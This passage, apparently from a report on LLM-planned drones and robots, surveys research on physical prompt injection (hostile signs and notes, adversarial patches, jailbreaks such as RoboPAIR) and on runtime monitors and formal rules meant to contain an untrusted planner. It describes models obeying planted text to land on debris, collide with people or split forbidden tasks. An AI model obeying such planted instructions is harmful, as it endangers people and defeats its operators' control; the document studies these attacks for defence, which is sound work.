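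Hostile text in a scene is the more realistic threat, because the attacker only needs to place it where the camera will see it. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a simulated drone had to choose between two roofs for an emergency landing, one clear and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92 per cent of runs when a sign there said it was safe.

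They also took photographs with the camera of a small real vehicle while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o ordered the vehicle forward in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, in 88 per cent with a printed sign on the obstacle and in over 92 per cent with one beside it. In one answer, it wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but still followed the sign. The attackers knew the model's task and standing instructions and could test signs on it in advance. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that works even when the attacker doesn't know what the operator has asked for. It succeeded in 70 to 98 per cent of cases in simulation and in more than 80 per cent on a ground vehicle, despite changes in distance and lighting.

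Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) report much lower averages in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They showed three models photographs of a table and asked each to plan how a robot arm should sort plastic fruit and vegetables into baskets. A note on the table carried one of 20 hostile messages or a harmless greeting. Over 5,670 trials, the greeting never changed the result, while the hostile notes succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Qwen3-VL-32B.

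An adversary who has tested the hostile notes beforehand will use only the best one, so the average success rate understates the threat. The average would be a fair forecast if the notes turned up at random, as faults do. Five of the notes looked like ordinary labels and never worked on any model. One that claimed the operator's authority worked 80 per cent of the time, averaged over the three models. Even if it worked every time on the other two, it must have worked at least about 40 per cent of the time on Qwen, whose average was 5 per cent.

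In 99.9 per cent of the 1,105 successful attacks, the explanation given with the plan mentioned the note, so the model had read the text and followed it. Better vision would not have prevented these failures. Stating the sorting rule in the operator's command raised Gemini's failure rate from 21 to 41 per cent, partly because hostile notes could then rewrite the rule.

When several robots share one planner, a single text can affect them all. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to run robots in a simulated kitchen and gave it hostile text urging the robot to break things or put a knife in the microwave. The table gives the results of 80 runs with one robot.

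| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Carried out at least part of the attacker's goal, failed its own task | 44 |
| Carried out at least part of the attacker's goal, completed its own task | 10 |
| Failed at both | 20 |
| Resisted and completed its own task | 6 |

These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the text went straight to the model, with no camera that might misread it, and because the robot finished this task only 7 times in 10 even without an attack. The ten runs in the second row would look like successes to a supervisor who checks only whether the job got done.

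When one call to the model planned for two robots, hostile text in the first robot's observations led the second robot to carry out hostile actions in all five runs, although the second robot's own observations were clean. Hostile text in the second robot's observations never affected the first robot, probably because the model wrote the first robot's action before it reached that text. Using a separate call for each robot reduced the spread from one robot to the other but did not stop it.

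Some newer robots have no separate planner and controller. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements directly, so an attacker can disrupt those movements with a pattern that contains no words. In physical tests reported by *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), an adversarial pattern cut a robot arm's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials under each condition. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed a patterned ball three centimetres wide in view of two such models, and average success across 13 tasks fell by 31 to 40 per cent.

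Both results count failed tasks, and an attacker who can make a robot fail cannot necessarily choose what it does instead. When a task fails, a monitor on speed and position could still prevent a collision, but it could not complete the task. An attacker who cannot cause harm may therefore still be able to stop the mission.

### Stronger models are not reliably harder to mislead

Kekatos and colleagues found that susceptibility to planted instructions does not simply fall as models get stronger. They studied seven planners, using planted text that tried to make a group of vehicles divide a forbidden task among themselves. Weaker open models complied. The strongest hosted models refused the explicit request but complied when the attackers reframed it or delivered it in harmless-looking pieces. The paper summarizes this finding without giving a success rate for each model, so it does not support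 any particular ranking.

Tests outside robotics, some with newer models, gave similar results. *PlanFlip* (2026) attacked nine models, including GPT-5, that were planning work for groups of software agents. Without a reviewer, the attack succeeded every time on all nine. When a second copy of the same model reviewed the plans, some models neutralised the attack and others still let it through. *PlanFlip* attributes the attack's success to hostile text that imitates official requirements, which developers train more capable models to follow closely. This would also explain why the reviewer sometimes fails, since it has the same training as the planner.

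*Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) used false descriptions to attack planners that assign work according to how each agent describes itself. Of six models, GPT-5 was the most affected by one of the attacks and Kimi-K2.5 the least. In one test, the share of tasks completed fell from 68.6 to 46 per cent. A drone planner that reads each vehicle's documentation, as Scout AI's does, is similarly vulnerable if an opponent can alter the documents.

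*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for wearable cameras and found that larger models were generally easier to mislead, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model among the most susceptible. Its 32-billion-parameter relative was the most resistant model in the sorting tests. The attacks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Samarakoon and colleagues' explanation that the smaller model mostly ignored text in the scene. Burbano and colleagues similarly found that signs designed on one set of pictures worked almost as well on new pictures with GPT-4o but lost effectiveness with a smaller model, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better reading. A buyer therefore cannot infer resistance from general ability, though these results do not prove that future models will stay vulnerable.

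### Assuming that the planner is compromised

A planner must read text from outside to do its job. No set of tests can show that it resists every hostile text, since testers cover only the attacks they thought of. The opponent can also try thousands of texts in private, on an open-weight model or one taken from a captured drone, before using one that works. Engineers therefore have no failure rate they can rely on in a calculation. The only safe assumption is that the opponent chooses everything the planner writes.

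Under this assumption, the planner must have no command that changes or disables the monitor, and the monitor must take its maps and positions from sources that the planner cannot alter. The planner's explanation of why an action is safe does not count as evidence. Engineers also cannot multiply the failure rates of several vehicles that run the same model, as they might with independent parts. Safety margins must be larger, as in the braking example, to allow for the worst that the untrusted software could do before the fallback takes effect.

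*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) argues that robots need safeguards outside the planner as well as better training. It reports that its safeguard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out under worst-case jailbreaks from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent.

The planner's resistance still matters. A monitor that keeps the drone out of the village cannot prevent it from landing on a roof covered in debris unless the monitor also has a rule about landing sites and a sensor that can detect the debris.

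Suppose hostile text takes over one planner in 30 per cent of attempts and a more resistant planner in 5 per cent, and the monitor's rules cover 90 per cent of the harmful plans that could result. If harmful plans arose at random, 3 per cent of attempts would cause harm with the first planner and 0.5 per cent with the second. An opponent who knows the rules will aim only for plans they do not cover, which raises the rates to 30 and 5 per cent and leaves the planner's resistance as the only protection.

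Some defences are also simple to add or reduce normal performance very little. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple ones. An instruction to ignore text in the scene cut successful attacks by 75 to 100 per cent, depending on the model, and a second check of each plan by the same model cut them by 85 to 100 per cent. Painting over all text before the image reached the model stopped every attack. For vision-language-action models, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) retrained the part that processes images to withstand hostile patterns, with only 1.6 per cent more failures when there was no attack.

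These are good reasons to harden the planner, but not to relax the monitor. The sorting tests used a fixed list of notes, so it remains open whether the defences would survive notes designed to beat them. The most effective defence also has a drawback on a battlefield, because a drone that cannot read a hostile sign cannot read the word "hospital" on a roof.

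## Which rules a monitor can decide and enforce

If an opponent can choose everything the planner outputs, the vehicle is only as safe as the rules its monitor enforces. Some orders cannot be made into such rules because of their logical form. Others have a suitable form but depend on a fact or judgement that the monitor lacks. Better sensors may supply a missing fact, but they cannot make an order enforceable if its logical form prevents it.

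### Bad events and good events

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a system as an endless sequence of states, and a rule as the set of runs that satisfy it. If a run ends, they repeat its last state for ever. They define two kinds of rule:

- A safety property says that some bad event never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a point in the run after which no continuation can put things right.
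- A liveness property says that some good event eventually happens. Every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies the rule.

"Safety" is a technical term here and does not mean that the rule protects anyone. "Never report to base" is a safety property.

Take the rule "never enter the village" and this record of events:

```
take off, search the tree line, enter the village
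```

After the second event, a monitor can conclude only that the drone has not broken the rule so far. The third event breaks the rule, and nothing the drone does afterwards can change that. A finite record can therefore show that the drone broke this rule, but never that it will always follow it.

The rule "the casualty eventually reaches the hospital" works the other way round:

```
pick up the casualty, fly, fly, fly
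```

No finite record can refute the rule, because delivery could still be the next event, but a single delivery would confirm it.

Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property. If the casualty must arrive within 60 minutes, a record that reaches minute 61 without a delivery violates the rule, whatever happens later. In practice every flight has such a deadline because the battery runs out, but detecting the violation at that point is too late to help the casualty.

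Many orders combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Stay over the bridge until the convoy has crossed" forbids leaving early (safety) and presupposes that the convoy will cross (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every rule is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so engineers can, in principle, split an order and give the monitor the safety part.

Safety and liveness also need different proofs. Safety proofs use an argument like the induction behind runtime assurance. Liveness proofs must show that the system keeps getting closer to the good event and cannot postpone it forever.

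### Rules that no record settles

A rule is monitorable if, after any finite record of events, some further finite series of events would settle whether the rule is satisfied or violated. The usual definition comes from a 2006 paper by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, which *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) still cites. The village rule is monitorable because an entry would settle it, and the rule about one casualty is monitorable because a delivery would.

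The rule "the drone must report to base again and again, forever" is not monitorable. After any finite record, the drone might keep reporting forever or never report again, so the monitor's verdict is always "unknown". Alpern and Schneider give a similar example, a process that must make progress infinitely often, and point out that the good thing it requires is an infinite collection of events.

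A small change of wording can determine whether a rule is monitorable. "This casualty eventually reaches the hospital" is monitorable, but "every casualty eventually reaches the hospital" is not, because another casualty may always follow the last one. The usual remedy is to add a time limit. "Report at least every ten minutes" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation as soon as ten minutes pass without a report.

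Ferrando describes predictive monitors, which can also reach a verdict sooner, from fewer observations, by using a model of the system to rule out some futures. If a drone has five minutes of battery left and is 20 minutes from the hospital, such a monitor can determine immediately that the drone will not deliver the casualty. The verdict may be wrong if the model is inaccurate.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

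Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only halt the program before a forbidden one. It shows that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can judge each run on its own, decide without relying on future steps, and reject any bad run after a finite time. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

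The first condition excludes some rules about secrecy. An enemy who sees a drone leave the battlefield heading north may learn where its base is, but that depends on which way the drone would have headed if the base had been somewhere else. A record of one flight does not contain that information. Engineers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as requiring every drone to leave heading west. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop leaks all work this way, and that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless behaviour.

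A monitor that works by halting the program still cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so halting cannot prevent the violation. If the limit were a number of program steps instead, halting would prevent it.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by separating actions that a monitor can block from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

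- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until the time has passed.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units. After a request and three clock ticks, nothing has gone wrong yet. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block a tick.

Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the first, because it can block every event that would break that rule. Basin and colleagues show that a program can determine in advance whether a rule is enforceable, provided a machine with a fixed number of states can check the rule. For some richer kinds of rule, they prove that no program can do this in every case.

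A drone's monitor can observe events such as gusts, jamming and the movements of other people, but it cannot prevent them. It therefore cannot enforce "Never be within 50 metres of a civilian", even though this is a safety property, because a civilian can walk up to a hovering drone. It can enforce "Never fly towards a civilian who is less than 50 metres away", which concerns only the drone's own movement, if it can detect the civilian and act early enough.

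Halting works less well on a vehicle. Schneider assumes that a halted program produces no further events, but if a drone's software halts in flight, the drone keeps moving and then falls. A drone's monitor therefore needs a fallback.

Several halting monitors can enforce all their rules at once, because halting never breaks a safety property. But monitors with fallbacks can conflict, for example when one fallback makes the drone climb to avoid a building while another makes it descend to avoid an aircraft.

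### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor that can edit a program's actions can enforce more rules than a monitor that can only halt the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) study such a monitor, which they call an edit automaton, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. It can suppress an action the program attempts, or insert one the program did not attempt. They require that its output always obeys the rule, and that it does not change the meaning of a run that already obeyed the rule.

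One example is the rule that any program that takes an action must eventually write an audit record. This is a liveness property, so a halting monitor cannot enforce it. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action while replying to the program as if the action had gone through. When the audit record appears, the automaton releases everything in order. If the record never appears, the automaton releases nothing, which complies with the rule because the rule only applies once an action has been taken.

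The method works for infinite renewal properties, provided that a program can check every finite record and that doing nothing is allowed. Ligatti and colleagues use this term for rules that an endless run obeys exactly when its record so far obeys them at infinitely many points. These include every safety property and some, but not all, liveness properties. The rule "every drone that takes off eventually lands" is not one of them. If a new drone always takes off before the previous one lands, some drone is always in the air, so the monitor never has a complete set of actions to release, even if every drone eventually lands.

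Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that some actions cannot be held back in this way. A monitor cannot hold back an email and report it as sent if the program then needs the reply, and an action that depends on the time may have a different effect later. Most of a vehicle's actions have one or both of these problems. A monitor can delay saving a file for a minute with the same result, but if it delays a left turn for a minute while a drone flies at 15 metres a second, the drone will turn 900 metres farther on and end up somewhere else. The monitor also cannot report the turn as done, because the next position report will show that the drone has not turned.

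Inserting an action is harder still. To insert an audit record, a monitor only has to write it. To insert a landing, it needs a drone with enough battery to reach a suitable place. The manoeuvre takes time, it may fail, and it changes what the drone can do next. The monitor therefore has to predict the motion and start early enough. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), a paper on data-protection rules, labels each event by whether the monitor can observe, suppress or cause it. For a drone that carries casualties, the labels might look like this:

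| Event | Observe | Suppress | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock tick | Yes | No | No |
| A person approaches | If a sensor detects them | No | No |
| Sending an image | Yes | Yes | If the link works |
| Braking | Yes | Yes | If the motors work |
| Delivery to a hospital | Yes | Yes | If the drone can get there |

Research on enforcement has moved towards physical systems. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) covers systems that must respond continuously. The monitor therefore can't halt the system or delay an event, and must correct a bad event immediately. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) adds a model of continuous motion, which lets the monitor act between the controller's commands.

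One example is a car with a faulty cruise control. The car starts at 10 metres a second, 95 metres behind another car that drives at a constant 13.89. It must stay more than 10 metres behind, and the monitor's model allows the car to speed up only when the gap is at least 100 metres. The controller's first command to accelerate comes after one second, when the gap is 98.9 metres and growing by 3.9 metres a second, so the monitor delays the command until 1.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again and no command is due, so the monitor inserts one to hold the speed. At 9 seconds it suppresses a command to accelerate, and at 10.67 it inserts one to slow down. Without the monitor, the gap would have fallen below 10 metres. The front car never changes speed, so the example does not show whether an inserted command would come in time if that car braked hard.

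### Following data through a changing network

A monitor can sometimes easily check a rule that its rule language cannot express. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper on surveillance swarms, describes such a rule for software that plans medical evacuations. Casualty records may go only to approved medical computers. The software can open channels between computers during a mission, so the rule forbids keeping a record on any computer from which the record could reach an unapproved one through one or more open channels.

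Many monitors take rules written in first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to "every record" or "some computer" and to earlier and later times. Such a formula can easily state that a channel runs from A to B, or that channels run from A to some computer X and from X to B. Longer chains need longer formulas. Kekatos and colleagues argue that no single formula in the version they use, metric first-order temporal logic, can correctly express whether a chain of any length connects A to B in networks of every size. Their proof sketch relies on a known theorem that first-order logic cannot define reachability for all finite networks. The time operators do not help, because they refer to different moments, whereas the whole chain may exist at one moment.

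By their own account, this has "little practical bite" on its own. If engineers know which computers could ever be in the network, they can write a formula that lists every possible route and checks whether all the channels on it are open. Such a formula stays correct when channels open or close, but it may be very long. Between two computers in a network of five, there are up to 16 routes that visit no computer twice, and in a network of ten there are up to 109,601. A formula that lists only the routes open at the start would be shorter, but it would go out of date as soon as a new channel opened.

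The result limits only one family of languages, not monitors in general. Temporal logics with recursion can express the rule, and an ordinary search program can check it. Kekatos and colleagues use a shortest-path search, and their whole monitor averaged about five microseconds per event in the evacuation tests on a laptop-class processor.

### Four orders

"Keep out of the village" is the easiest order for a monitor to check and enforce, because it is a safety property and only the drone's own movement can break it. A monitor can enforce it in principle, but it needs an accurate map, a reliable position and enough room to stop the drone.

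"Deliver the casualty within an hour" is also a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the drone cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing while the drone is stopped. A monitor with a fallback sometimes can. Suppose the hospital is 18 kilometres from the casualty and the drone flies at 15 metres a second, so the direct flight takes 20 minutes. Once the casualty is on board, the monitor can allow detours until minute 40 and then send the drone straight to the hospital. This is a recoverable set measured in minutes, and as with braking, it needs a margin for wind. If the drone reaches the casualty after minute 40, no monitor can get the casualty to the hospital in time, and a better formula would not help because the limit is physical.

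Kekatos and colleagues use a rule that is easier to check. Their monitor blocks an evacuation flight for an urgent casualty unless somebody reported the casualty within the past hour. It can decide this from past events alone, and it can enforce the rule by preventing the launch. But blocking a launch 61 minutes after the last report satisfies the rule while leaving the casualty on the ground. They acknowledge that their framework cannot express the duty to get the casualty to a surgeon.

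"Strike only combatants" also has a suitable logical form, because a strike on a civilian is an identifiable bad event and a monitor can block the release of a weapon. A camera may show clothing, a rifle or a vehicle, but it does not show a person's legal status, which the monitor needs to apply the rule. A surrendering soldier, for example, is protected even though he is in uniform. An image classifier can estimate legal status, but the guarantee then depends on the classifier being right.

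Kekatos and colleagues met a similar problem with perfidy, the abuse of protected status to betray an enemy's trust. Perfidy depends on intent, which a monitor cannot establish. Their monitor therefore uses facts it can check, and blocks an aircraft with a medical marking from crossing the front line if it carries non-medical cargo. For strikes, engineers could use a list of targets that a commander has approved. The monitor can enforce the list, but if the list is wrong, an approved strike can still kill a civilian. Forbidding all strikes would guarantee compliance with the original order without any need to identify combatants, but it would also prevent every lawful strike.

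Applying the rule "keep harm proportionate" takes judgement as well as facts. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Because the rule bans a kind of attack, it is again a safety property. A sensor might help estimate how many civilians are nearby, but it cannot observe the commander's plans, on which the military advantage depends. Even if the harm and the advantage were both known exactly, somebody would still have to decide how much harm the advantage could justify, and the two have no common unit.

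A monitor can enforce a limit that a commander sets, for example by blocking a strike if it estimates that more than two civilians are within the blast radius. The commander makes the judgement in advance, and the monitor applies the same limit to minor and important targets unless the commander sets separate ones.

A related order requires the drone to choose the least harmful way of achieving the same aim. This order compares what the drone did with what it could have done, so, like the secrecy rule, it cannot be judged from the record of a single flight. To check it, a monitor would need a model that predicts the results of the alternatives.

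## Turning orders into rules a machine can check

A monitor can enforce the order "Keep out of the village" only after somebody translates it into a formula. The guarantee then covers the formula, whether or not it matches what the commander meant. The second condition of the guarantee, that the rule captures the harm, therefore depends on the translation.

### One sentence, three formulas

Take a slightly more realistic order: "Do not enter the village without authorisation." Much of the research on translating orders uses linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula contains propositions, which are true or false at each moment, and joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). Four operators refer to time:

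- G p: p is true now and at every later moment.
- F p: p is true now or at some later moment.
- X p: p is true at the next moment.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every moment before that.

An engineer first has to define the propositions, such as "inside", which is true when the drone is in the village. The order does not specify where the village ends, whether an outlying farm belongs to it, or whether flying over the village at 120 metres counts as entering. The engineer also has to decide whether the rule applies to the drone's estimated position or to every position it might occupy, given the error in the estimate.

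Let "authorised" be true while a valid authorisation exists. The order does not specify whose authorisation counts or how long it lasts. Suppose the engineer requires a signed message from the company commander, valid for ten minutes. Under this or any other choice, the planner must not be able to set the value of "authorised".

The two propositions can then fit together in at least three reasonable ways:

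```
A: (¬inside U authorised) ∨ G ¬inside
B: G((¬inside ∧ X inside) → X authorised)
C: G(inside → authorised)
```

Under A, the drone must stay out until the first authorisation, or forever if none arrives. Under B, it needs a valid authorisation each time it enters. Under C, it needs one the whole time it is inside. Suppose the commander authorises entry at 13:00, and the drone enters at 13:05, leaves at 13:12 and enters again at 13:20.

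| Time | Event | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:05 | Drone enters | Obeyed | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| 13:10 | Authorisation expires, drone still inside | Obeyed | Obeyed | Violated |
| 13:20 | Drone enters again | Obeyed | Violated | Already violated |

Most commanders would probably reject A, because a single authorisation allows the drone into the village for the rest of the mission. The gap in B is less obvious. A drone that takes off inside the village never crosses the boundary inwards, so B does not restrict it until it leaves. C closes both gaps, but the monitor then has to make the drone start leaving before 13:10, which changes the recoverable set.

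The second half of A also matters because "¬inside U authorised" on its own requires an authorisation to arrive eventually, so a drone that stayed outside all day without one would break the rule. The English word "until" doesn't always imply that the authorisation must arrive.

### How often language models get the formula right

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked six language models to translate 15 requirements from real software documents into logical formulas. They had each model translate every requirement five times, in separate sessions, and judged all 450 results by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83 per cent right, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63 per cent. Newer models may well do better.

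These averages hide large differences between requirements. The models translated two of the 15 correctly every time, but they got one right in only 5 of 30 attempts. It allows manual override of an automatic control mode except during EMCON and HERO, two military conditions that restrict radio emissions. With the letters replaced by words, GPT 5-mini's formula was:

```
G((automatic ∧ ¬EMCON ∧ ¬HERO) → X override_permitted)
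```

This formula does not forbid overrides during EMCON, because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. During EMCON the first half is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system permits an override. A monitor enforcing it would never block the override that the requirement forbids. The requirement also needs a second formula, G((EMCON ∨ HERO) → ¬override_permitted). The mistake matters for military orders because rules of engagement often state a permission followed by exceptions.

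Under another requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas covered just one of the two roles, and 27 per cent were correct.

Longer requirements are harder to translate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. Given only a plain instruction to translate, GPT-4o got 49 right, or 43.8 per cent. It found 98.5 per cent of the individual propositions but combined them wrongly. For example, it treated "unless" as "and not", which lost the idea that one condition lasts until another ends it. Four methods that gave the translation more structure scored 90 to 97 per cent on standard academic test sentences, which were about a third as long. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little without the sentences used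 to measure it.

Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. Their scores do not cover an order like "report by 14:00", which needs a logic that can express deadlines.

### A protected model that writes rules during the mission

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* presents RoboGuard, a safeguard that uses a language model to write rules while the robot works. Its designers supply three rules in ordinary words: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. The robot builds a map of regions and objects, with links that show where it can travel and which objects it can reach from each region.

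A second language model, separate from the planner, reads the three rules, the map and the list of robot commands. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes LTL formulas about specific actions. For example, if the map shows a construction site in region 4, the model might write G ¬goto(region_4). This model does not receive the operator's request, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner does not reach it directly.

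Conventional software then translates the plan into the same propositions and runs it through an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that accepts only plans satisfying the formulas. If the plan passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software produces a plan that satisfies the formulas and stays as close as possible to the original.

A test on a real robot shows one reason to write rules during the mission. An attacker got the planner to send the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the search. When the robot found a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule against moving towards that person, which prevented the collision. An engineer could not have put the person's location into a formula before the mission.

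*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* tested each attack in simulation with 70 harmful requests in each of three environments, for a total of 210 trials per attack. The table shows the share of trials in which the paper counted the attack as successful.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Request placed in a fixed misleading text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
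| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map and RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 2.5 per cent therefore applies only to attackers who had not practised against RoboGuard. An opponent who has captured a robot could practise, so 5.2 per cent is the more relevant figure for a battlefield. RoboGuard stopped none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, but the simulated scenes were harder.

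RoboGuard guarantees that the final plan is safe according to the formulas, whatever the planner proposed, but it does not guarantee that the formulas are correct. In a further test in a simulated office building, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 12.8 per cent when the rule-writing model had to answer without reasoning step by step, and to 25.7 per cent when its output was also made more random. The enforcement software was the same throughout, so the extra failures came from worse formulas. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* counts the enforcement of formal rules among the most rigorous defences available, but in RoboGuard that rigour does not cover the first step, in which a language model writes the rules.

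### A person who approves each formula

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) uses a language model to translate each constraint into a formula, which a human expert reviews before it is used. If the expert rejects the formula, the model tries again. SafePilot uses LTL for constraints about order in time and first-order logic for constraints about objects, such as a rule that a robot arm must not pick up a block while holding another.

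The planner then writes a complete plan, and verification software checks it against the approved formulas. If the plan fails, the planner receives the faulty steps and the constraint they violate, then writes a new plan. In one example, a driver has to visit cities C and D before going to G. The first plan reached G without visiting D. After the verifier reported this, the planner wrote a longer route through both cities, which passed.

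For difficult tasks, SafePilot first splits the goal into smaller ones. It judges difficulty by the planner's confidence, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. If one part keeps failing, SafePilot replans an earlier part. If the attempts run out, it reports failure and releases no plan. That is acceptable before take-off, but a drone already in the air would need a fallback.

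Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 route problems with 7 to 15 cities. They compared it with three simpler versions: one that did not split goals, one that told the planner only that its plan was invalid, and one that allowed a single attempt. SafePilot solved the most problems in both sets. A single attempt almost never produced a valid plan when there were many blocks, and SafePilot's success rate also fell noticeably as blocks were added. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, so current planners might need fewer attempts.

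In the worked example, the formula still differed from the original sentence after a human approved it. The sentence was "You should have been to C and D before you go to G", and the approved formula was G(¬g U (c ∧ d)), where each lowercase letter becomes true once the driver has reached that city. The U operator requires the driver to eventually visit both C and D, while the sentence requires this only if the driver goes to G. The difference has no effect in the example because G is one of the destinations. If the formula were reused for a trip that ended elsewhere, the verifier would reject routes that the sentence allows.

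### Rules that no language model writes

In a third design, engineers write the rules as formulas before the robot runs, and no language model has access to them. Rodríguez and Sánchez built a system of this kind for a simulated four-legged robot in *SafeTap*, presented at the KR 2026 conference on knowledge representation. A language model turns commands such as "trot slowly and turn left" into actions, and a shield corrects any action that would break a rule.

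Each action is a string of 17 bits, called a bit-vector. Eight bits describe which feet touch the ground now and next, two give the gait, four give a speed from 0 to 15, and the rest control turning, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits describe the surroundings: terrain, slope, distance to obstacles, wind, battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot. One rule limits the speed to 3 on slippery terrain:

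```
G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
```

A program builds the shield from the rules by treating the problem as a game between the shield and the environment. At each step, the environment can produce any of the 1,048,576 readings that 20 bits allow, and the shield must respond with an action that obeys the rules and leaves it able to obey them at every later step. The positions from which it can always do this form a discrete recoverable set. If the robot starts in one of them, the program produces the shield as a table of states and responses. If not, the engineers learn before deployment that no shield can enforce those rules.

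The proof shows that the actions the robot carries out satisfy the formula for every possible sequence of proposed actions and every sequence of readings that the encoding allows. The rules can also contain assumptions about the environment, for example that the slope changes by at most two levels per step. The proof then covers only environments that meet those assumptions.

The proof does not establish that the terrain bits match the ground. If a sensor reports ice as flat ground, the shield lets the robot gallop across it. The proof also does not establish that a speed of 3 is slow enough to prevent a fall, because that depends on physics that the formula leaves out. Finally, the shield does not check whether the robot does what the operator wanted. When researchers entered irrelevant commands, the translation model still produced valid actions every time, and the shield ensured only that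 those actions were permitted.

Rodríguez and Sánchez ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps on each of four simulated robots. Without the shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times when a person gave the commands and 560 times when a language model did, or about once in every thousand steps. Explaining earlier corrections to the model reduced its count to 356. With the shield, there were no violations. The proof implies this result, so the runs test the software that implements the shield, not whether the rules are right. The shield needed about a tenth of a millisecond per step. The paper also reports less than four milliseconds for each call to the language model, which looks implausibly fast, so the timing comparison may be unreliable.

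### What the proof leaves out

RoboGuard, SafePilot and SafeTap all prove something about a formula, but none proves that the formula matches the commander's intention. No mathematical method could prove this, because the intention is not in a form that a proof can use.

The problem is more serious when a language model writes the formula, because runtime assurance treats the planner as untrusted but then relies on another untrusted component to define what counts as safe. The induction proof still works, but it may prove that the drone follows the wrong rule. Ferrando warns that nobody can take model-written properties at face value, because subtle flaws might undermine the guarantees that monitoring is meant to provide. He accepts language models for drafting, but argues that building the monitor and enforcing its rules must remain formal.

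Even a fairly accurate translator is a weak basis for a guarantee when a mission needs several rules. The best first-attempt score in Newcomb and Ochoa's tests was 83 per cent. If a model translated each rule with that accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all the rules right in only 16 per cent of missions that need ten. With 99 per cent accuracy per rule, the figure would be 90 per cent.

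Operators notice and complain when a formula is too strict, because it stops the drone from doing something useful, but a formula that is too loose has no visible effect until the drone does something harmful. Ma and colleagues call formulas that are grammatical but wrong "silent failures".

The best argument for having a model write the rules is that sometimes there would otherwise be no rule. RoboGuard's model derived a rule about a person nobody had known about in advance, and the whole system greatly reduced successful attacks. RoboGuard is therefore a useful filter with a measured failure rate, but it does not provide a guarantee that would let engineers ignore the planner's behaviour, because they would also have to trust the model that writes the rules.

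### Ways to check a formula

Human review is the most obvious remedy. In Ma and colleagues' study, experts corrected all 13 wrong formulas within ten minutes, using a diagram of each requirement's logical structure. However, the evaluation had already identified those formulas by comparing them with reference translations, and a commander giving a new order has no reference translation. The result therefore doesn't show how many errors experts would find without being told which formulas were wrong. Newcomb and Ochoa expect reviewers to need some knowledge of temporal logic to tell a correct formula from a merely plausible one. Few commanders have that knowledge, and nobody has time to review a rule written during a flight.

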